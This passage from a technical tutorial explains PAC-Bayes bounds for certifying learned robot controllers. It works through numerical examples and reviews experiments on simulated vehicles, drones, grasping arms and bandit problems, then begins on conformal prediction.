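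Engineers usually choose the P that makes the bound as low as possible. For a closely related bound, Alquier shows that the best P gives each controller a weight proportional to

P₀(π) × e^(−λ × training cost of π)

where λ is a number fixed in advance. With 50 equally weighted candidates, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the best λ is about 260. A controller with 100 collisions in the 1,000 fields then gets about 180 times less weight than one with 80. Doubling a controller's reference weight has the same effect as striking 2.7 collisions from its record, so with this much data even a strong prior opinion can't do much for a controller that drives badly.

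### What a good guess is worth

Suppose N = 1,000, δ = 0.01, and the engineers put all the learned weight on one controller. The KL divergence is then log(1/p), where p is that controller's reference weight.

| Reference weight of the chosen controller | KL divergence | Term added to the training cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.066 |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| 1/50 | 3.9 | 0.080 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.106 |
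| 0 | infinite | infinite |

Engineers who gave the controller a prior weight of about one in a million get a bound 2.6 percentage points higher than engineers who gave it and 49 others equal weight. They can make up for their low prior weight by collecting more data, since about 1,800 environments would bring their added term down to 0.080. Engineers who gave the controller half of the prior weight would need only about 730 environments to reach the same value.

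The reference weights have to add up to 1, so favouring some controllers means giving others less weight. This loosens the bound for those others only slightly, because the weight enters through a logarithm. Engineers who strongly favour one candidate can give it half of the weight and spread the other half evenly over all 50. If they are right, the added term is 0.069. If another candidate turns out best, its reference weight is 1/100 and the added term is 0.082, hardly more than the 0.080 they would have had with equal weights. They should not give their favourite all of the weight, because the bound for every other controller would then be infinite.

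### Where the proof uses the reference distribution

Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved the version of the bound that contains log(2√N/δ). The proof measures the gap between an observed rate a and a true rate b by the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with these probabilities:

kl(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

1. Take one controller, fixed before the data, with training cost a and expected cost b. Averaged over repeated samples of N environments, e^(N × kl(a‖b)) is at most 2√N if N is at least 8. The exponential grows so fast that large gaps must be rare. This step uses the independence of the draws and the limits of 0 and 1 on the cost, but nothing else about the environment distribution.
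2. What holds for each controller also holds for an average over controllers with the weights P₀. One can swap the order of the two averages, so that the average over controllers comes first and the average over samples second. This swap requires P₀ to be the same for every sample.
3. Now replace P₀ by P. For any function f of the controllers, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P₀. This inequality, which Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan proved in its general form, holds for any two distributions, so P may depend on the data. It is also where the KL divergence enters the bound.
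4. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. Because kl is convex, the gap between the two average costs is at most the average gap. In at least a fraction 1 − δ of samples, therefore,

N × kl(training cost of P ‖ expected cost of P) ≤ KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)

The square-root form follows because kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)².

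P₀ only supplies the weights for an average, and any weights fixed in advance will do. The proof doesn't require controllers with a large reference weight to drive well, so a mistaken opinion about the controllers makes the bound looser but not false. In the Bayesian calculation with 1,000 imaginary clean runs, by contrast, the claim's validity depended on the engineers' belief.

Maurer reduced the log(2N) in an earlier version of the theorem to log(2√N). In the example with a reference weight of 1/50, this lowers the added term from 0.090 to 0.080, about the same reduction as a much better prior would give. He also shows that most steps of the proof are nearly tight and identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest.

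The bound can still fail if other assumptions are false. If the wheels slip at random, Majumdar and colleagues treat the slip as a second random draw alongside the controller. The slip adds nothing to the KL divergence because it has the same distribution under P₀ and P. But engineers who compute the training cost in a simulator need a correct model of how the wheels slip. If the real wheels slip more often than the simulated ones, the bound can be false.

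### Inverting the KL divergence

The square root makes the bound easy to read, but using the inequality in step 4 directly gives a tighter one. The engineers know the training cost and the right-hand side of that inequality, so they can look for the largest expected cost b that satisfies it. There is no simple formula for b, but a computer finds it almost instantly.

With N = 1,000, δ = 0.01 and a training cost of 0.08, the two forms compare as follows:

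| Reference weight of the chosen controller | Square-root bound | Inverted bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 0.149 | 0.123 |
| 1/50 | 0.160 | 0.130 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.186 | 0.150 |

Giving the right controller half of the weight and using the square-root form of the bound yields almost the same result as giving it one part in a million and using the inverted form. Inversion helps most for safe controllers, because a rate near zero fluctuates less from sample to sample than a rate near one half. For a controller with a reference weight of 1/50 and no collisions in 1,000 fields, inversion gives a bound of 1.3% instead of 8.0%. At a training cost of one half, the two forms give practically equal bounds.

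*How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) gives a generic proof that allows other convex measures of the gap in place of kl, so the square-root and inverted forms belong to a large family of bounds.

Dividing the 1% error rate equally among 50 candidates can give a tighter bound than even the inverted PAC-Bayes bound. With no failures in 1,000 fields, any one candidate gets a bound of 0.85%, compared with 1.3% from the inverted bound. The difference comes from the term log(2√N), which is part of what the PAC-Bayes bound adds to cover every possible weighting of the controllers. The older method of dividing the error rate is therefore better for choosing one controller from a handful of candidates. PAC-Bayes bounds are worth using when there are too many candidates to count, or when the engineers want to spread the weight over several of them.

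### Choosing the weights after seeing the data

Step 2 of the proof fails if the engineers choose the reference distribution after seeing the sampled environments. An extreme case, similar to the setting of the no-free-lunch theorem, shows how much can go wrong.

Suppose there is a vast but finite number of possible fields, and the vehicle can pass each one safely on only one side. A controller is any assignment of "left" or "right" to the fields, and the reference distribution gives every assignment the same weight. The engineers see 1,000 different fields and spread the learned weight evenly over all assignments that are correct in every one. The training loss is zero, but half of these assignments pick the wrong side in any new field, so the vehicle crashes in about 50% of new fields.

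Each observed field halves the number of remaining assignments, so the KL divergence is 1,000 × log 2, or 693. With zero training cost, the inverted bound is

1 − e^(−(693 + 8.75)/1000) = 0.504

The bound is correct and almost exact. The reference distribution gave every assignment equal weight, so the vehicle learned nothing about new fields, and the bound reflects that.

Now suppose the engineers choose the reference distribution after seeing the fields and make it equal to the learned distribution. The KL divergence drops to zero and the same formula gives 0.9%, but the vehicle drives exactly as before and still crashes in half of new fields. The formula is therefore valid only if the reference distribution does not depend on those observed fields, though the distribution need not be right.

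### Fifty steering rules

Majumdar and colleagues presented a first version of their method at a robotics conference in 2018. To their knowledge, it was the first attempt to guarantee how well learned controllers perform in new environments for robots with continuous motion, complicated dynamics and rich sensor data. Their main experiment used the simulated vehicle and its 50 steering rules.

The researchers gave all 50 rules the same reference weight and ran every rule in every sampled field. Each run took about a hundredth of a second, so the 50,000 runs for N = 1,000 take about eight minutes of computing. With a finite set of candidates, minimising the square-root bound becomes a series of convex optimisation problems, which a computer can solve without getting stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal. The published figures are inverted bounds at 99% confidence.

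| Sampled environments | Bound on the expected cost | Estimated true cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.135 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

Increasing the number of fields from 100 to 10,000 reduced the gap between bound and truth from 9.1 to 1.3 percentage points. The first 100 fields were enough to find good rules among the 50, and the other 9,900 mainly helped prove that those rules were good.

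A better reference distribution could not have lowered the bound much. With 50 equally weighted candidate rules, the KL divergence is at most log 50, or 3.9. Even if the researchers had known the best rule beforehand and given it all of the weight, a bound of 0.130 at a training cost of 0.08 would only have fallen to 0.121. The more valuable prior knowledge went into the form that all 50 rules share, and choosing that form doesn't add to the KL divergence.

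### More flexible controllers

The researchers then allowed the weights for the 20 distance readings to take any values, as long as the left and right weights mirrored each other, so only ten were free. The learned and reference distributions were now both bell curves over these ten weights, with the reference centred on one of the hand-designed rules.

Learning by small adjustments doesn't work with a cost of 0 or 1, because a tiny change in steering usually doesn't turn a collision into a success. The researchers therefore trained with a smoother cost that depends on the vehicle's smallest distance to an obstacle. They could still compute the final bound for collisions because the theorem covers every learned distribution, however they arrived at it. They also had to estimate the training cost from 30,000 randomly drawn controllers, and set aside a tenth of the 1% error rate for mistakes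 in that estimate.

With 100 sampled fields, the more flexible controllers had a bound of 0.224 and a true collision rate of about 7.5%. With the same number of fields, the 50 fixed rules had a bound of 0.178 and a true collision rate of 8.7%. Someone who chose the method with the stronger guarantee would therefore have picked the one that crashes slightly more often.

For grasping, Majumdar and colleagues simulated a robot arm lifting objects from a table. They chose 2,000 training objects at random from ShapeNet, a database of more than 50,000 three-dimensional models. A neural network used a depth image of the object to choose a position and an angle for the gripper. Most of its layers came from a network that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs, and only the last three layers were trainable. The reference distribution encoded the common-sense idea that an object's centre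 of mass is a reasonable place to grip.

The bound guaranteed an average success rate of 70.6% on new objects from the same source, and the arm lifted 82.0% of 1,000 test objects. Part of the gap is probably unrelated to the prior. The researchers estimated the failure rate on the training objects from only 1,000 sampled networks, and they suspect that using more would have improved the bound. If that estimate was 18%, as on the test objects, allowing for error in the estimate would by itself raise the figure to 23%.

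A network of the same design trained without the KL term succeeded on about 78% of the test objects. This suggests that staying close to the reference distribution helps a controller perform well, as well as making a guarantee possible, though one comparison between two networks is weak evidence.

The researchers also flew a 75-gram drone through a netted area with cylindrical obstacles. Using 1,000 simulated environments, they chose a distribution over 100 steering rules with a guaranteed average success rate of 88.6%. On the real drone, 18 of 20 flights succeeded. This is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, because a drone with a true success rate of only 75% would still succeed in 18 or more of 20 flights 9% of the time. The guarantee also covers only environments drawn from the simulator's distribution, so the flights mostly tested whether the simulator was realistic.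 The drone has no obstacle sensor, so the researchers computed its distance readings from a motion-capture system, which made the task easier than it would be for a fully independent drone.

Researchers have since used PAC-Bayes bounds in robot learning both as certificates for controllers and as training objectives, according to *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review and tutorial. The review stresses that such a guarantee is meaningful only if the data-generating process has the statistical properties the theorem requires.

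### A controller drawn at random

The bound limits the average cost over controllers, and a single controller can be much worse than the average. If the expected cost is at most 0.121, controllers that collide in more than half of all fields may still hold up to 24% of the learned weight. This matters a great deal if a manufacturer draws one controller and installs it in every vehicle, but not if a vehicle draws a new controller before every run, because only the average counts then.

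With a finite set of candidates, the engineers can avoid the problem by putting all the learned weight on one controller, as in the worked example. The KL divergence is then the logarithm of 1 divided by that controller's reference weight. They can't do this with neural networks, whose weights are continuous. Under a bell curve, every exact setting of those weights has probability zero, so the KL divergence for a single network is infinite, and the learned distribution has to keep some spread.

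Alquier describes a bound for a single controller drawn from the learned distribution P. It replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of the ratio of the learned density to the reference density at that controller, and it holds with probability 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw. The KL divergence is the average of this logarithm over controllers drawn from P, so the bound for a typical draw is about as tight as before, but the bound for an unlucky draw can be looser. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may prefer a fixed controller where safety is critical, and leave methods for obtaining one to future work.

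The bound is also an average over environments, so it has the same weakness as marginal coverage. It assumes that the distribution of fields doesn't change, although a variant allows a limited change.

### Costs dominated by the worst candidate

The proof needs costs between 0 and 1, but many quantities in control have no natural maximum. Engineers can impose one by capping or rescaling the cost, but *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) argues that this is often unsuitable, because the worst possible controller then determines the bound.

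Suppose the engineers want to limit how far a vehicle strays from its planned path. The controllers they favour stray by 0.1 metres on average, but an unstable one among the candidates could end up 100 metres away. They therefore divide all distances by 100 to bring them between 0 and 1. With 1,000 environments and a reference weight of 1/50, the inverted bound for a favoured controller is about 1.6 metres, or 16 times the observed average. The 100-metre range is due to a controller that nobody would use, but lowering that controller's reference weight doesn't help, because the proof accounts for the range of distances separately from the weights.

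Removing unstable controllers from the candidates would help. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) does this with neural networks whose design guarantees that the controlled system remains stable. Such a design requires knowledge of the system, and unlike a reference distribution, that knowledge must be correct for the stability guarantee to hold.

### When the bound becomes vacuous

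A bound is vacuous if it was already obvious, such as a failure rate of at most 100%. With 50 equally weighted candidates and 1,000 environments, the reference distribution can't make the bound vacuous, because it adds at most 3.9 to the KL divergence. A single controller with a training cost of 0.09 would need a reference weight of about 10^−715 for its square-root bound to reach 1.

Neural networks easily reach such numbers. Alquier's example is a small network that sorts 100-by-100-pixel images into two classes. It has about a million weights, each either −1 or +1, and all 2^1,000,100 settings get the same reference weight. Even if the network classifies all 10,000 training images correctly, the square-root formula only bounds its error rate below 5.9, or 590%. (Alquier's own figure is 13.58, which doesn't follow from the formula he uses, but any bound above 1 is uninformative.) A million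 images would lower the bound to 0.59, which is still above the 0.5 error rate expected from tossing a coin.

The same happens with bell curves. If the reference and learned distributions have the same spread, moving the centre of one weight by one standard deviation during learning adds one half to the KL divergence. Moving all the weights this far in a network with 4,000 of them gives a KL divergence of 2,000. With 1,000 environments and no failures in training, even the inverted bound on the failure rate is 87%. The bound would be true, but too loose to help anyone decide whether the network is safe, even though the network may be excellent.

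The bound depends on more than the number of weights. The learned layers of the grasping network had at least 25,000 weights, yet its bound was 0.294 with 2,000 objects. That bound implies a KL divergence of at most about 690, so the root-mean-square change in the weights during learning was less than a quarter of a reference standard deviation. The layers trained on photographs and the rule of gripping near the centre of mass probably made such a small change sufficient, since the network could already grasp many objects before it learned from the 2,000 in the sample.

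## Where a useful prior over controllers comes from

A network with thousands of weights needs a prior that already favours good controllers, as the grasping network's did, if its bound is to be informative. Engineers may build this prior from any information except the sampled environments used to compute the bound.

Engineers can, for example, use old flight logs to choose the prior P₀. If they then draw N new environments from D, the bound holds even if the logs are misleading. It may not hold if the logs come from some of those N environments.

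### Setting aside part of the data

Engineers can split their environments into two parts, using one to build the reference distribution and the other to compute the bound. Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, did this for a simulated drone among obstacles and a simulated four-legged robot on rough terrain. They trained a neural network on the first part with evolutionary strategies, a method that tries random variations of the weights and shifts towards those that perform better. This produced a normal distribution over the weights, from which they drew a finite number of networks. They gave each network the same probability in the reference distribution, then used the remaining environments to reweight the networks. The bounds guaranteed that the robots would cross 75 to 80% of new environments on average.

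Splitting the environments can greatly tighten a nearly vacuous bound. In the earlier example with 4,000 network weights, training moved every weight by one standard deviation, and 1,000 environments without a failure gave a bound of 87%. Suppose the engineers instead train on 500 environments and draw 50 networks from the trained distribution, one of which never fails in the other 500 environments. The KL divergence is now at most log 50, however far training on the first 500 moved the weights, and the inverted bound is 2.4% at 99% confidence.

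Veer and Majumdar also built knowledge into the form of the controller. Their network uses a depth image to pick a short manoeuvre, or motion primitive, from a library that draws on knowledge of how the robot moves. Like the shared form of the 50 steering rules, this inductive bias adds nothing to the KL divergence.

Splitting the data need not make the controller worse. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* proves this for the weighting by e^(−λ × training cost) described earlier. If engineers apply this rule to the first part of the data with a proportional share of λ, and then to the second part with the rest, the two exponentials multiply to give the same weights as one pass over all the data. The controllers are therefore the same, but the bound uses fewer environments and a better reference distribution. In the experiments, this bound was tighter.

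### Demonstrations by an expert

People can often show a robot what to do more easily than they can write down a weighting of controllers. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, recorded a person guiding a simulated robot arm through 300 successful mug grasps, which took about an hour. They trained a neural network to reproduce these grasps. The network takes a depth image and ten random numbers as input, and different numbers lead to different grasps along the rim of the same mug.

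After this training, the researchers froze the network's weights. The reference distribution was a standard bell curve over the ten random numbers, and fine-tuning in new environments changed only its centre and spread. The KL divergence is therefore computed over ten numbers, however many weights the network has. The researchers used the same approach to push boxes across a table and to drive a robot around furniture. All guarantees hold at 99% confidence.

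| Task | Fine-tuning environments | Success before fine-tuning | Guaranteed success | Success in new simulated environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 83.3% | 93.0% | 98.4% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 84.2% | 88.8% | 93.7% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 74.9% | 79.1% | 86.4% |
| Indoor navigation | 1,000 | 65.4% | 74.1% | 79.9% |

The demonstrations may come from a different distribution of environments, and the expert may be clumsy. The fine-tuning environments are still independent draws from D, so bad demonstrations only worsen the robot's starting point and loosen the bound.

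Strictly speaking, the guarantee for mugs covers only new rescaled copies of the shapes used in fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues divided 50 mug models into groups for demonstration, fine-tuning and testing, and rescaled them to create the environments. The 500 fine-tuning environments therefore contain fewer than 50 original shapes. The arm's 98.4% success rate on the test models is separate evidence that it can handle other shapes.

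On a real arm, 74 of 75 grasps succeeded. In the easy version of box pushing, three rounds of 15 trials had success rates of 80%, 87% and 93%, two of them below the guaranteed 88.8%. The researchers suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences between simulated and real motion caused the shortfall. Chance could also explain it. The arm succeeded in 39 of the 45 trials. If the trials were independent and the true success rate were 88.8%, it would do that badly or worse about 39% of the time.

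### An inaccurate model of environments

Engineers sometimes know more about the environments than about the controllers. For example, they know that a mug is roughly a hollow cylinder but may be unable to say which network weights are promising. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) turn this kind of knowledge into a reference distribution. They start from a sample of N real environments and a generative model, which is a program that produces synthetic environments at random.

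1. Draw 50 synthetic data sets from the generative model, each with 50 environments.
2. Train one controller on each data set, always with the same algorithm. Give each of the 50 data sets a reference weight of 1/50.
3. Run all 50 controllers in each of the N real environments and record their average costs.
4. Find the new weights for the 50 data sets that minimise the PAC-Bayes bound.

Step 2 again uses evolutionary strategies. This algorithm normally involves chance, so the researchers fixed the random seed to make each data set lead to exactly one controller. Step 4 is a convex optimisation problem. For the drone below, step 2 took six to eight hours of computing, and the steps with real environments took at most about 17 minutes.

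The bound is a variant that Veer and Majumdar had also used:

expected cost ≤ ( √(training cost + R) + √R )², where R = (KL + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N

Veer and Majumdar show that it is tighter than the simple square-root bound whenever its value is below one quarter.

The theorem requires the KL divergence between two distributions over controllers, but nobody has a formula for these distributions when the controllers are networks produced by a training algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues use the data-processing inequality to avoid this problem. According to this inequality, applying the same fixed rule to draws from two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. The rule can make the distributions harder to tell apart by mapping different inputs to the same output, but it can't create new differences between them.

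Suppose all the learned weight goes to data set 1. The KL divergence between the learned and reference weightings of the data sets is then log 50, or 3.9. If data sets 1 and 2 produce the same controller, that controller has a reference weight of 2/50, so the KL divergence between the distributions over controllers is only log 25, or 3.2. Using 3.9 makes the bound slightly looser, but it remains valid.

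With only 50 data sets, the engineers could also compute the KL divergence on the controllers directly, by checking which controllers are identical. The inequality would be more useful if they adjusted the generative model itself, for example the average width of its cylinders, because the trained networks would then follow a continuous distribution. Agarwal and colleagues leave this to future work.

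A bad generative model, such as one that produced only empty rooms, would loosen the bound but not invalidate it, because the engineers fix the model before they look at the real environments.

### Drones and mugs

Agarwal and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated drone in a tunnel with 23 cylinders. A network with about 14,000 weights takes a depth image and selects one of 25 manoeuvres. The "real" environments were also simulated, and the generative model differed from them only in the number of cylinders. The researchers tried six numbers from 10 to 30. The bounds generally improved as the number rose, and 30 cylinders gave a better reference distribution than the correct number, 23. Perhaps controllers that train in crowded tunnels learn to pass through narrower gaps.

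The next table compares the model with 30 cylinders with Veer and Majumdar's method of setting data aside, when both use the same number of real environments.

| Real environments | Bound, generative model | Measured cost | Bound, data set aside | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 980 | 20.9% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
| 1,480 | 19.6% | 13.8% | 26.0% | 18.3% |
| 4,480 | 16.8% | 13.9% | 21.5% | 18.4% |

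Most of the improvement came from better flying. With 4,480 environments the bounds differ by 4.8 percentage points and the measured costs by 4.6. With 980 environments the bounds differ by 8.9 points, of which about three come from greater tightness. At this sample size, all six generative models gave better bounds than setting data aside. (Engineers who pick the best of six models after seeing the bounds have to divide the permitted error rate among the six. This would raise the bounds in the table by less than one percentage point.)

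Agarwal and colleagues overstate the drone's results when they summarise their findings as guaranteed success in 80 to 95% of new environments. The cost of a flight was the share of its 12 manoeuvres that the drone had not completed when it collided. A drone that always collided after ten manoeuvres would never finish the course, but its cost of 2/12, or 16.7%, would still satisfy the best bound in the table.

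For mugs the cost was 0 or 1, so the bound limits the failure rate. The generative model produced hollow cylinders of random size, and the real environments were the same 500 mugs that Ren and colleagues had used. The guaranteed success rate was 94.6%, compared with 93.0% when the reference distribution came from demonstrations. (The paper gives δ as 0.99, apparently a slip for 0.01.) The two groups used different versions of the bound, so the 1.6-point improvement is not due only to the reference distribution.

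A real arm succeeded in 29 of 30 grasps, made in three rounds with the same ten mugs. The researchers regard this as validating the bound. But even if the 30 grasps were independent, they would support a lower limit of only about 85% on the success rate at 95% confidence.

### Knowledge from an earlier task

Experience with an earlier task can also supply a reference distribution, but the new task may be less similar than it seems. *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, 2012) uses a PAC-Bayes bound to choose how far to rely on such experience. The goal is to estimate a controller's value function, which gives the expected total reward from each starting state, with later rewards counting for less. The distributions are therefore over value functions rather than controllers.

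In one experiment, an underpowered car had to get up a mountain. The researchers estimated the value function from a very large sample and centred the reference distribution on this estimate. They then changed the task and collected only 100 drives of five steps each. A number λ between 0 and 1 controlled how much the old estimate influenced the new one. At λ = 0 the result depended only on the new data, and at λ = 1 it was the standard Bayesian answer, which here lies halfway between the old estimate and the estimate from the new data alone. The researchers chose the λ with the lowest bound, as the theorem permits.

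A second experiment simulated electrical stimulation that suppresses epileptic seizures, using a computer model built from recordings of rat brain tissue. The old estimate came from stimulation once per second, and the new tasks were stimulation twice per second and no stimulation. The table gives average squared errors.

| New task | New data only | Standard Bayesian | λ chosen with the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
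| Car with doubled acceleration | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.03 (λ = 1) |
| Car with a very different reward | 0.03 | 2.38 | 0.07 (λ = 0.06) |
| Stimulation twice per second | 0.0044 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 (λ = 0.62) |
| No stimulation | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.69 (λ = 0.30) |

For the car, minimising the bound gave a nearly optimal λ both times. When the reward changed, the standard Bayesian estimate had about 80 times the error of an estimate from the new data alone, and minimising the bound avoided almost all of this extra error. In the seizure problem with no stimulation, the old estimate was misleading, but the chosen λ still gave it some influence, and the error was higher than with the new data alone. The λ that minimises the bound therefore does not always give the lowest error.

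### When equal weights do as well

A more informative reference distribution doesn't always help. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways to obtain one. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses among actions with unknown average rewards, as a doctor chooses among treatments. The learner in these tests had to use 1,000 records of past choices among ten actions to find a good action and guarantee its reward. None of the learned reference distributions gave a better guarantee or a higher reward than equal weights.

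The researchers point out that equal weights were good enough. With ten actions, the KL divergence from equal weights is at most log 10, or about 2.3, so even a perfect reference distribution could reduce it only slightly. Majumdar and colleagues' 50 steering rules left similarly little room for improvement.

Some of the methods in the comparison let the reference distribution depend on the same data as the bound. One of them requires differential privacy, which means that changing a single record may alter the probability of any choice of reference distribution by at most a factor of e^η. With 1,000 records, δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the dependence adds a penalty equivalent to raising the KL divergence by about 11. This could be worthwhile for a large network, but with ten actions the penalty is far larger than the 2.3 by which a better reference distribution could reduce the divergence.

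The result changed when the best action depended on the situation. Each situation had ten features, the learner had 10,000 records, and the candidate controllers had continuous weights. A reference distribution learned from part of the data gave both a better guarantee and a higher reward than a standard bell curve. The differentially private version still didn't help, because its penalty cancelled the gain once η was large enough to make the reference distribution informative. Flynn and colleagues conclude that setting data aside to learn the reference distribution seems to be the best method, at least when there are enough candidates.

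Engineers with several rough ideas can also prepare several reference distributions in advance and divide the permitted error rate among them. Dividing it equally among ten distributions has the same effect as adding log 10 to the KL divergence.

### Testing one controller instead

Engineers who set data aside could also do without PAC-Bayes by training on the first part, testing one finished controller on the second and using the Clopper–Pearson bound. When there are no failures, this bound is always tighter for the same controller and test environments. After 500 runs without a failure, it is 0.9% at 99% confidence, while the inverted PAC-Bayes bound is 1.7% even if the KL divergence is zero.

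PAC-Bayes can make up for this by using the second part to choose a better controller. Suppose the engineers train 50 candidates on 500 environments. A typical candidate fails in 10% of environments and the best one in 6%, and the observed failure rates match these values.

| Use of the other 500 environments | Upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| Test one typical candidate | 13.5% |
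| PAC-Bayes, with all learned weight on the best candidate | 12.7% |
| Divide the error rate equally among the 50 candidates | 10.7% |
| Choose the best candidate on 250, test it on the other 250 | 10.4% |

PAC-Bayes does better than testing a typical candidate, but worse than the two simpler ways of finding the best candidate. (The last row assumes that 250 environments are enough to identify the best candidate.) The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that, if the reference distribution needs no data, we can use every environment both for training and for computing the bound.

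A short calculation shows when this matters. Suppose that both methods lead to a controller without failures. PAC-Bayes uses all N environments for the bound, and the alternative keeps a share s of them for the test. The PAC-Bayes bound is tighter if

KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N) < log(1/δ) × (1/s − 1)

At 99% confidence and with half of the environments kept for the test, the right-hand side is 4.6. With 50 environments, PAC-Bayes gives the tighter guarantee if the KL divergence is below about 2, so the reference distribution has to be good. With 1,000 environments, the KL divergence has to be below 0.46, and from 2,500 on, PAC-Bayes can't give the tighter guarantee. But if the controller needs 90% of the data for training, the right-hand side rises to 41, and with 1,000 environments PAC-Bayes gives the tighter guarantee up to a KL divergence of 37. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when data are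 scarce or when the controller would be clearly worse if trained without the environments kept for testing.

Ren and colleagues' navigation results allow a rough check on a real learning problem. Fine-tuning on 1,000 environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 74.1%. Fine-tuning on 500 reduced the true success rate only slightly, from 79.9% to 79.1%. If they had tested this version on the other 500 environments and seen the expected number of failures, Clopper–Pearson would have given a guarantee of about 74.4%, making the two methods practically equal.

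Flynn and colleagues found that PAC-Bayes gave a better guarantee than two methods that hold out a test set on almost every problem. They trained neural networks on half of the data and used these as the reference distribution for the other half. On one problem, the guaranteed reward was 0.91 and the actual reward was 0.94. Each recorded reward in these problems is weighted to correct for how often the learner's predecessor chose that action, so a simple count of failures doesn't apply.

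A held-out test has the practical advantage that it covers one fixed controller, while the usual PAC-Bayes bound covers a random draw.

### An existing controller and built-in stability

For many machines, engineers already have a controller that works reasonably well, and they can centre the reference distribution on it. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control* illustrates this with a system that has a single state x:

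next x = 0.8x + 0.1u + noise, with u = −(kx + β)

Here u is the control input, and the task is to choose the gain k and the offset β. The reference distribution for k is a bell curve centered on the gain given by the linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook formula for the best gain when the system is linear and known and the cost is quadratic. The guarantee remains valid because the formula uses the equation of motion and none of the sampled noise.

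The offset β should cancel the average noise, which is 0.3. Engineers who know only that this average lies between −0.5 and 0.5 can spread the reference distribution for β evenly from −5 to 5. With a rough estimate, they can use a bell curve around the ideal value of 3, which gave tighter bounds in the experiments. With only eight noise recordings, both distributions led to controllers close to the ideal one, while the controller that performed best on those recordings was further away.

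Stability is a separate piece of knowledge. Here, a controlled system is stable if disturbances of finite total energy cause only movements of finite total energy. For more complicated systems, the controller uses a model to predict the next state and treats the difference between the predicted and measured states as the disturbance. A neural network then turns the disturbances into control inputs. If the system is stable without control and the network is stable, the combination is stable for every setting of the network's weights.

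This design again requires the engineers to know the equation of motion, the system to be stable already or have a simple stabilising controller, and the disturbances to have finite total energy, which excludes endless random noise of constant strength. An error in the model can lead the engineers to choose an unstable controller. In the one-dimensional example, every gain between −2 and 18 is stable under the model. But if the input acts with a factor of 0.2 instead of 0.1, a gain of 10 multiplies the state by −1.2 at each step, so the state grows without limit. A model error can also invalidate the PAC-Bayes bound, because the engineers use the same equation to compute each candidate's cost under the recorded noise.

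The method keeps the cost below an upper limit by using a function that rises almost in proportion to small costs and then levels off. A run with three times the chosen reference cost then counts almost as much as one with a hundred times that cost, so the guarantee gives little information about how bad the worst runs are.

### Unknown linear systems

Engineers who don't want to flatten large costs need other assumptions. In *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems*, Luo, Pu and colleagues (2026) consider machines from one production line. Each machine follows a linear equation, next x = Ax + Bu + noise, but A and B vary from machine to machine, and the engineers know neither their values nor their distribution. The bound applies directly to a quadratic cost, which has no upper limit. In simulations where the classical controller for a fully known system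 is optimal, the learned controllers performed about as well.

Instead of a limit on the cost, the engineers have to supply limits on every entry of the matrices A and B and on the strength of the noise. The system must also be linear, and extreme noise values must be no more frequent than under a normal distribution. If one of the limits is too narrow, the bound can be false.

Correct limits can still make the bound useless. Suppose A is 1.1, B is 0.5 and the controller sets u = −0.6x. Each step then multiplies the state by 0.8. But the bound ignores the signs of the two effects and adds their sizes, as if the state could grow by a factor of 1.4. Over 20 steps, this produces a factor of 1.4^40, or about 700,000. With noise of variance 1 and equal cost weights on state and input, the expected cost is about 68, while the bound exceeds 17 million at 99% confidence. In the theorem as stated,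 a larger sample of machines doesn't remove this problem. The bound is better suited to short runs, or to machines that would stay stable even if all effects added up in the worst way.

### Data from successive steps

Bounds that use every step of a run as a data point, such as the 2025 bound by Zitouni and colleagues, again require an assumption about how quickly the influence of the system's past fades. Fard and colleagues rely on the same kind of assumption.

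Dependence between steps can greatly reduce how much the data count for. Suppose that at least half of the probability distribution of the system's state after ten steps is the same wherever the system starts. A million steps then count for about as much as 580 independent ones under the formula that Fard and colleagues cite. If the engineers think that the effect of the starting state fades faster than it does, they overestimate the equivalent number of independent steps, and their bound can be false. Bounds for whole runs avoid this risk, but they need a new environment for every data point.

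## Models and simulators that tighten a guarantee

Engineers who compute each candidate controller's cost from an equation of motion can get a false bound if the equation is wrong. They can use a model more safely if they measure its errors in real runs and allow for these errors in the guarantee. Conformal prediction does this for the outcome of a single run, and prediction-powered inference does it for an average over many runs. In both methods, the interval is shorter when the model is good and longer when it is bad, but it is valid either way.

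### Nineteen calibration runs

Suppose the engineers have a model that predicts, from the description of an obstacle field, how close the vehicle will come to a cylinder. The model could be a simulator, a neural network or a rule of thumb. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used form of conformal prediction:

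1. Run the vehicle in n new fields that played no part in building the model.
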